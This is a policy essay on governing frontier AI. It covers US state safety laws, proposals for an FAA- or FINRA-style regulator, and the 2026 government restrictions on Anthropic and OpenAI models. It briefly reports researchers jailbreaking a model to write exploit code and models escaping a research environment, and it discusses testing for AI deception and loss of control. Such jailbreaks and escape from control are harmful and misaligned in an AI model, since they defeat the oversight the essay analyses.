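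| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
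| Power to withdraw a model on safety grounds | No | No | No | Yes |

The state laws turn a company's promises into legal duties, but the company still chooses what to promise. In the biological example, a developer could raise its danger threshold from two to three times the searchers' success rate. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but no state official could reject the change. An Illinois auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, not whether the framework was strict enough.

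The state fines are also small. In August 2026, Kahn reported that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, which is $1 million about every eight minutes. An EU fine of three per cent of that revenue would be almost $2 billion, so it could change a company's decision about a release in a way that a single state fine could not. The states have other ways to influence developers. A lawsuit by an attorney general would be embarrassing, and a company can't easily withdraw from California, New York and Illinois, which lawmakers estimate make up roughly 40 per cent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

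Politics helps explain why the state laws are so mild. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit that requirement.

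### An aviation regulator for AI

By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that transparency was no longer enough. The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of flaws in widely used software. Amodei argued that the cyber danger was now clear and that biological dangers might soon follow. In his essay, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States and can ground planes that it considers unsafe.

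Amodei wants mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk in a model, the government could block or reverse its release.

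Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would publish a report on the four risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get access to the full report and the developer's most capable models, and publish its own view of whether the developer's conclusions were right.

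The framework sets out several ways to give the government power over releases. In one of them, an agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards in place.

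The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. In the biological example, the evaluator might find that a simple trick gets past the filters on a model that doubled novices' success. If the evaluator concluded that the remaining risk was significant, the agency could act even if the company had reported otherwise.

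This version of Anthropic's framework is looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval before an airline can carry passengers in a new design. An AI developer would not need permission for each release, and the agency would step in only after a problem with the reports or the evaluation. Anthropic also suggests that governments could start with lighter powers and strengthen them later.

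Several safeguards would make it harder for an administration to favour some companies or punish those it disliked. The agency could act only on the four listed grounds, not on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in a fast court procedure. Governments could also require the agency to sue before imposing any penalty, with temporary measures allowed in emergencies. However, these limits would make the agency depend heavily on evaluators, since it could not stop a dangerous model on risk grounds if both the developer and the evaluator had missed the danger.

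Developers might look for a lenient evaluator. To address this, Anthropic proposes that the government rate evaluators and, in important cases, randomly assign the best ones to developers. But the company admits that a mature profession of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

The computing threshold is another weak point. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that developers can make up for less training by letting a model make many attempts or reason for longer when it answers. A capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴, which is below the threshold in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic expects that governments may eventually need a threshold based on what models can do.

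Amodei's case for waiting still has some force. The evidence of danger is strongest for cyberattacks. Loss of control is harder to define and test for, so a law that covers it now could require the wrong tests. The framework allows for this by having an agency update its guidance as knowledge improves.

When the essay appeared, its ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would also override state AI laws, which Anthropic opposes unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals. Congress had passed no such law by early December.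 Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, called the kind of agency Amodei wants "a DMV for AI". The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office that issues driving licences, and it is notorious for long waits. In posts quoted by Kahn, Sacks predicted that models would queue for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

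Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules require. Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies or less capable models, so the rules would slow the largest developers, including Anthropic. Kahn added that most people accept driving tests and vehicle inspections despite the DMV's poor reputation, and that food safety rules have not stopped San Francisco from having more than 3,000 restaurants.

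Whether a queue forms depends mainly on the number of testers. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and one team needs six weeks to test each model. That makes 120 weeks of work a year. Three teams that each work 45 weeks a year could finish it with time to spare. Two teams could do only 90 weeks of it, so the backlog would grow by 30 weeks every year. Sacks's prediction would come true if Congress created the agency but did not pay for enough staff, and government salaries make that a real danger.

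Even a well-staffed agency would cause some delay. But if every model waits six weeks, developers can work on the next one in the meantime, so releases come six weeks later but just as often. A foreign competitor would gain six weeks of sales on each model. That matters when Chinese developers are only some months behind, but a queue that keeps growing would be much worse.

Kahn points out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. This is a fairly weak reply, since a label costs much less than months of safety testing. A better reply is that China already requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch. Those assessments deal largely with political content, not with weapons or loss of control, but they are still a form of government approval. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite them.

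Sacks also objects that AI is too powerful to centralise, and an agency that can block models would concentrate power in the government. But the US government already used export controls to block Anthropic's models in June 2026, when no law set out when it could block a model for safety reasons. A statute with published grounds for blocking a model and quick access to the courts could limit that power, if it also stopped officials from using export controls to get around it.

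## The case for industry rules under government supervision

Supporters of supervised self-regulation want to combine an industry body's expertise and speed with a government's power to make every developer comply. Most of these proposals take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their starting point.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms, which trade shares and bonds for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and has overseen self-regulatory bodies in finance since 1934. Thomas explains how the system works.

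Every brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities, and no rival body offers easier terms. A company that wants to list its shares has more choice, since the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq each have their own rules. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA drafts its own rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and customer protection. A minor or uncontroversial change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it. For the next 60 days the public can comment and the SEC can reverse the change. To rewrite a rule, FINRA must first publish the draft for comment and then get the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

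FINRA's staff monitor firms, examine them and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The SEC also requires that people independent of the industry hold a majority on FINRA's board. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry governors need at least two public votes for a majority. The SEC pressed for more public members in the 1990s, after a scandal over the prices that dealers quoted to investors. This safeguard may not last. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, November 2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority.

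### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to set up a similar body for frontier AI. Industry would provide most of the money. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The plan has five parts:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Less capable models from start-ups and universities are exempt.
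2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, for signs of deception and for attempts to get around safeguards.
3. The body updates its tests regularly, perhaps every three months at first, and replaces those that have become too easy.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", developers may release a frontier model in the United States only if it passes them.
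5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Unlike the computing thresholds in state laws, benchmarks can also catch models that get their abilities from longer reasoning. But a developer that has seen a test can train its model to pass that particular test, so Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests once it has enough staff. At first, it would write tests in consultation with the developers.

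Thirty days is also short for some kinds of test. In the trial with 100 novices, the testers would have to recruit the participants, train them to work safely in a laboratory and give them time to finish the procedure. With only a month, a body would probably have to recruit its novices before it received the model, or rely on quicker tests, such as written questions about laboratory work, which are a weaker measure of real danger.

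The power to coordinate a slowdown addresses the race between developers most directly. In the two-company game, it could raise each company's score from 1 point to 3. The body would need protection from antitrust law to coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis does not specify who would call a slowdown, how serious the danger would have to be, or what would happen to a company that ignored the call.

The proposal won unusually broad praise. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who welcomed it, and even David Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that the body should ideally be running before the end of 2026. By early December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning the only such body, without federal oversight.

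### A body with the force of law

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April, three months before Hassabis did, and wants Congress to create it by statute. Any organisation with a model trained using 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations would have to join, including start-ups. The supervising agency would control this threshold so that members couldn't set it to suit themselves, and would eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

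The supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that already tests frontier models. The SEC has more experience overseeing industry bodies, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A candidate would need support from a majority of each group, and the agency could veto anyone they chose. In April, Thomas had proposed a seat for every member company, but by July preferred to let the companies elect fewer governors, so that no single company could easily push through a rule that hurt its rivals.

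The private board is also meant to protect the rules from politicians. According to Thomas, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* means that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The president could not dismiss the governors of a private body. This only partly addresses the fear that an AI agency would block models for political reasons, because the president would still control the supervising agency, which could veto governors, change rules and punish developers itself.

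An industry body with a legal monopoly might write one set of easy rules and then stop. Thomas would therefore let the agency demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. Developers would usually prefer to draft the rule themselves, so the threat alone might be enough to make the body write an adequate one.

The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, so no developer could threaten to withhold its fees. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. A staff of 200 would therefore cost $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026. The industry could easily afford that, while a federal agency on the ordinary pay scale could not hire such engineers.

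Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above the threshold on a test for biological risk. The four steps below follow that example and add the results of the trial with novices:

1. The developer must run a specified set of further tests and submit the results before release. One of them could be the trial with 100 novices.
2. If the results are inadequate, for instance because 22 model users succeed and only 10 searchers do, the developer must add safeguards or keep the model off the market.
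3. If the developer releases the model without finishing this process, the body can suspend the model and impose fines that carry the force of federal law.
4. If the body does nothing, the supervising agency can go to court to have the model suspended.

Under California's law, the developer sets its own danger threshold. Under this proposal, the threshold would be part of the body's rules, and a developer that wanted to raise it would have to persuade a board with a majority of outsiders, and then the agency.

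Punishing a large AI developer would be harder than punishing a broker. If FINRA expels one of its 3,000 members, the customers can move to another firm. Thomas expects the AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, and suspending one member's main model could interrupt a service that hundreds of millions of people use. The other members would gain many of those customers, so the suspended company could reasonably question their motives. In the July version, Thomas expects the body to handle lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and the agency to handle suspensions and large fines. That division seems sensible because the agency doesn't compete with the companies it would punish.

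Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the body had certified it. The agency would keep a register of models with published weights that had passed its tests, and companies could deploy such a model only if it was on the register. This would bring much of the business use of Chinese models under American rules, which a voluntary body cannot do. It would not stop people from downloading the weights and running a model at home.

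### Other ways to divide the work

Several other proposals combine private expertise with public authority. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have the government license several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers. Joining one would be voluntary, and a developer that joined and met the body's standards would get a safe harbour from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to plan a fraud, for example, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball would certify whole companies instead of single models because developers change their models almost every week.

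California's SB 813, a bill still pending when Thomas described it in April 2026, is similar. A state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", and companies that these organisations approved would get some protection from lawsuits.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. In the version Thomas describes, a group of experts appointed by the government sets the required outcomes and licenses auditors. A developer may not release a model until one of these auditors approves it.

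The four models from Mitch and colleagues deal with security against theft and misuse, and range from government enforcement to voluntary cooperation.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's supervised body | The body, with the agency's approval | The body's own staff | The body for lesser breaches, the agency for major ones |
| Ball's private governance | Competing private bodies | The same bodies | The bodies and the government, by taking away the safe harbour |
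| SB 813 | A state commission | Licensed verification organisations | The verifiers, by withholding protection from lawsuits |
| Regulatory markets | Government experts set the outcomes | Licensed auditors | The auditors, by refusing to approve a release |
| RAND: government enforcement | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Government inspectors and auditors | The institute, by penalties or suspension of operations |
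| RAND: authorisation for federal use | Federal purchasing authorities | Outside assessors | The government, by ending the right to sell to federal agencies |
| RAND: industry certification | An industry consortium | Outside assessors and a committee | The consortium, by publicity and loss of the certificate |
| RAND: voluntary cooperation | Each company, with government help | Nobody has a duty to | Customers and investors, if they notice |

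Both Ball's competing bodies and the licensed auditors could become too lenient in order to win clients. Suppose a certifier earns a profit of $20 million a year from each client, and its licence, which the government can withdraw, is worth $500 million in future profits. If softer tests would bring in one more client, they are profitable as long as they raise the yearly chance of losing the licence by less than 4 percentage points (4 per cent of $500 million is $20 million). Serious AI accidents are rare, so a lax certifier could prosper for years before anyone noticed its soft tests.

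Under one remedy Thomas describes in the private governance model, all members lose their protection from lawsuits if the body loses its licence over one member's accident. Developers therefore have a reason to choose a strict body and watch their fellow members. But the model also allows small bodies for specialised uses, and in a body with two members, each has only one other member to watch it.

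A single supervised body avoids this competition, but if its tests are bad, every developer in the country uses bad tests. With several bodies, one might discover a better method and the others could copy it, which is why Ball thinks it essential to license more than one.

Thomas has different objections to the other two proposals. SB 813 gives developers no direct part in writing standards, so the commission would know less about the models than the companies it governed. Participation is also voluntary, so a company in a hurry could do without the protection. In a regulatory market, the government's experts would need to run their own tests to check the auditors' results, so the government would pay for much of the work it meant to leave to the auditors.

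RAND's purchasing scheme depends on how much a developer wants federal contracts. If the security measures cost more than the contracts are worth, the developer can give them up. Industry certification has the same problem, and its incentives are even weaker, although Mitch and colleagues think companies may follow rules more sincerely when they helped write them. The main weakness of voluntary cooperation is that it can leave some developers out, whereas government enforcement is weakest on cost.

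### The White House plan

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government seemed likely to adopt the FINRA model. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. Developers had complained about the improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, and Wall Street firms were worried about cyberattacks. The plan would have given both industries a larger role in setting safety standards. Officials had not yet settled how to fund the regulator, which tests it would use or exactly what the SEC would do.

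The administration was already divided over AI. Tech Policy Press recounts that Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, saw Anthropic's Mythos model as a national security emergency. Sacks and his allies in venture capital wanted to protect a competitive industry from regulation. In their earlier dispute over the June executive order, some officials wanted mandatory testing, but Sacks secured a voluntary framework and a 30-day limit, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

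The same division reappeared in August. 张 reports in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that White House officials presented the FINRA-style plan to Trump and the main AI companies in the middle of the month. On a podcast released on 21 August, Sacks promoted a different model, the Motion Picture Association, whose voluntary film ratings he credited with sparing Hollywood more intrusive government intervention.

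That week Trump also called Mark Zuckerberg, who had concerns about the regulator. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach, but he did not ask Trump to drop the plan. In an essay that month, he had written that delaying new models by even a month would put America's lead over China at serious risk.

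By late August the draft executive order had stalled. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who saw the draft, which called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce the most advanced models. The order most likely stalled because Sacks and other sceptics kept it from getting enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg's call may have helped them, but it probably wasn't decisive, since officials were still discussing the proposal in early September. These accounts rely largely on anonymous officials, who have their own reasons to blame one side or the other.

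Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, describes the episode as part of a pattern in which Washington's proposals for binding review have repeatedly become voluntary after officials spoke to the industry. The next step, the Joint Commitment that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, also fits this pattern. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, report that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke beforehand of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but the accord contains no penalties.

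Even a signed order could not have created the body Thomas wants, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and give the rules the force of law. But a president can take preliminary steps. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and shield them from antitrust claims. The government could then refuse to buy AI from developers that did not follow the body's standards. This president or a later one could still do this.

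### From voluntary to compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and scientific director of the safety organisation LawZero, sees the practical appeal of starting with voluntary reviews. But in remarks that Kahn quotes, he said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. He also wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the body's standards.

Hassabis's plan would make review compulsory once the tests are "effective and robust", but it sets no deadline and names no one to decide when they meet that standard. Almost any result short of a disaster would give opponents of compulsory review a reason to wait. If the body finds nothing alarming in its first two years, they will argue that compulsory review is unnecessary, and if it finds a serious danger that the developer agrees to fix, they will argue that voluntary review works. Congress could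 prevent indefinite delay by setting a date, such as two years after the body opens, when review becomes compulsory unless Congress votes to postpone it.

Sacks has the opposite worry. According to Tech Policy Press, he told a senior official that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory, even after the draft executive order had been rewritten to forbid mandatory licensing. A firm date would satisfy Bengio but confirm Sacks's fears. Hassabis probably won broad support partly because he left the date open, so people who disagreed about the final arrangement could agree on the first step.

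### Independence, access and measurement

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call a FINRA-style body a reasonable answer to a real problem, but they think its success will depend on details that the proposals leave open.

When companies pay the people who judge them, those people may become too lenient, as the credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A public majority on the board helps less if its members gradually acquire ties to the industry. On a board like FINRA's, two public governors with such ties would be enough to give industry a majority.

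Nguyen and colleagues would therefore separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing equipment. Independent institutions with a record of serving the public would evaluate the models.

The outside money is hard to find. If it comes from Congress, politicians can cut it whenever they dislike a standard, which Thomas wants to avoid. Thomas's levy on computing power is a compromise. The industry would still bear part of the cost, but a legally required levy is more like a tax than a client's fee, and a developer can't reduce it by complaining about a strict test.

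Testers also need access to the models. Companies now grant it one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it. Nguyen and colleagues want multi-year agreements that tie funding to access, including access to models that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach makes access to internal models especially important, because OpenAI's models escaped from a research environment. A review in the 30 days before release may come too late to prevent such an accident. Thomas would require internal models to pass safety tests as well.

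Measurement may be the hardest problem, since nobody has a settled method for assessing frontier models. Models outgrow the tests, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate for one version may mean little after the next update. Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a developer's procedures and its continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model. They also want the body to state that its early findings are provisional, which would be more honest than a simple pass. But a developer can follow an approved procedure and still release a dangerous model, so the body would also need to test the models themselves.

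The FINRA model offers no guidance on handling secrets. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would help attackers. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the body publish general ratings, give detailed findings only to the developer concerned, and classify the most dangerous details. They want these categories in place from the first day because officials tend to classify more and more information without set limits.

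Others doubt that better design would be enough. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas's design partly reflects this view, since the agency could write rules and punish developers when the self-regulatory body failed to. The criticism applies much more strongly to Hassabis's voluntary first stage.

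### The constitutional limit

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts limit how much public power Congress can give to private organisations. A private body may help to govern an industry only if a public agency supervises it and has the final say. Thomas notes that some courts also require that the agency be able to change the body's rules. In 2022, a federal appeals court struck down the powers of a private horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change its rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change them.

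The doctrine may slow an AI body down. In April, Thomas suggested that minor changes, such as a new version of a test, could take effect at once, as they do at FINRA. By July, Thomas had concluded that the agency would have to approve every new rule. If the body revised its tests every 13 weeks and approval took six weeks, each test would be six weeks old before anyone had to use it. The agency could perhaps approve a general rule and let the body change the test questions under it. Courts might then have to decide when a new question counts as a new rule.

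Punishment raises the same issue. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An industry body that found a dangerous model already in use might also have to wait for its supervisor's review before suspending it. The supervising agency would therefore need emergency powers of its own and enough staff to use them within hours.

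The more closely an agency supervises a private body, the more that body resembles part of the government. The Cato Institute (2026) calls this the "federalization of self-regulation". Over the decades, the SEC has taken more and more control of financial rules from the private bodies it oversees. The Cato Institute accepts that some of this was justified, because those bodies can fine companies and exclude them from the market. Other critics complain that the private bodies are accountable to too few people. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) refers to an earlier Examiner article that called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". It still supports such a body for frontier AI, because AI develops faster than agencies can make rules through the ordinary federal process.

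Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give a public agency the same advantages by raising its salaries, funding it from a levy on industry, freeing it from slow procedures and putting company experts on its technical committees. But Thomas replies that Congress has never given all of these to one agency, while it has repeatedly created supervised industry bodies. Some US bank regulators are already funded by fees from banks and pay salaries above the ordinary federal scale, though far below $1 million. If Congress were willing to go much further for AI, the main remaining reason for a private body would be that the president could not dismiss its board.

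## Which rules a developer can better predict

Many months before a release, a developer has to guess which rules will apply on launch day. It can guess wrong if it doesn't know what a rule requires, if it misjudges how officials or auditors will apply the rule, or if the rule changes before the launch.

In the trial with 100 novices, a developer that has read the standard knows that its model must not double the searchers' success rate, but it may not know how the checker will treat an uncertain result just below that threshold. If the rule-writer lowers the threshold a month before launch, from 2 to 1.5, a developer that had prepared for the old one has to start again.

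Developers can learn what a rule requires from its published text, but to learn how checkers will apply it, they need earlier decisions that the checkers have explained. They also can't know how long the rule will last unless there is some limit on the power of whoever can change it.

Other people also rely on the rules. A hospital that builds software on a model wants to know whether the model will still be available next month. The public wants to know whether the safeguards a company described last year are still in place. A frontier safety framework is highly predictable for the company that wrote it, since that company decides when to change it, but customers, rivals and the public have to guess when it will change.

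### Stability and notice

If a rule has a 10 per cent chance of changing in any quarter, the probability that it stays the same for a year is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If the chance is 2 per cent a quarter, the probability is about 92 per cent.

A developer cares how much warning it gets of a rule change, as well as how likely the change is. Suppose the rule with the 10 per cent chance of changing never changes without a year's notice, while the steadier rule can change overnight. A developer six months from launch can be certain what the less stable rule will require, because any change that could affect the launch would already be public. Under the steadier rule, the developer runs a 4 per cent risk of a change before launch (1 − 0.98²), possibly in the last week, when the model is finished and new safeguards cost the most.

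Notice helps less with longer projects. If the launch is two years away, any change that the rule-writer announces in the first year will take effect by the launch. The developer has a 66 per cent chance of avoiding a change, compared with 85 per cent under the steadier rule (0.98⁸), though it would still have a year to adapt to any change.

These figures depend on the assumption that a change is equally likely in every quarter. In practice, governments tend to change rules after a new model frightens them, and companies tend to change them when compliance becomes expensive. A rule that has lasted through several quiet years may therefore be less reliable than its record suggests.

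### The interventions of June and July 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a voluntary review of new models lasting up to 30 days, which seemed a light and limited demand on developers. A May draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

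The order's text in the Federal Register gives developers less certainty than this suggests. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", and the order sets no limit on the wait between that release and a public one. It also leaves the term "covered frontier model" undefined, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Its disclaimer about mandatory licensing restricts only what officials can do under one section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

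The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, it received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

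Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including one from China, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit.

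Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. But it could hardly have foreseen the order, even if the government was right about the danger. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so Anthropic had already done much of what the voluntary framework was meant to encourage.

Its lawyers could not have relied on past practice either. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely was not an export. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported the department's concern about foreign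 military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreigner in the world.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June, a second letter allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after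 a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

Next, on 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the first case in which the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it gave the model to around 20 companies and shared their names with the government. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

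The public release came 13 days later. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries in the meantime. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government and the companies appear to be settling access to each model "case-by-case, in real time".

OpenAI's experience was less disruptive than Anthropic's because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. But it was no easier to plan for, since no public rule specified what OpenAI had to change or how long the preview would last.

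### A framework the public cannot read

In August, the administration finished the review framework that the June order required. Publishing it then could have ended much of this uncertainty, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework. Large developers had read it by September, but open-source developers had largely missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

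The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the non-profit.

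Conner says it is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to a company like Anthropic, which had let Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable before launch. If the framework forbids such sharing, a developer that seeks a British review could break a rule it has never seen.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the framework's test questions secret, because a published test of hacking ability could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to pass it. These reasons don't justify hiding the deadlines, the kinds of models covered or the way to appeal.

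In August, the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Together they let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

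OpenAI formally agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6. But two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor's model off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to expect bad consequences if it refused. The comparison with licensing is therefore fair, except that an ordinary licensing system sets out what applicants must do to get a licence.

Without published criteria, companies also can't tell whether officials are responding to a danger or to a dispute with the company. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might legitimately have restricted the same models. But Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) says companies without clear rules can end up "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy". In June,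 developers also had to work out which official mattered most, because the treasury secretary and the national cyber director disagreed about how to respond to AI.

Customers had even less basis for predicting what the government would do. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order against Anthropic, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Tech Policy Press expects few foreign businesses to depend heavily on models that Washington can order "unplugged overnight". Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the order undermined the administration's own programme to sell American AI abroad.

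### State laws and preemption

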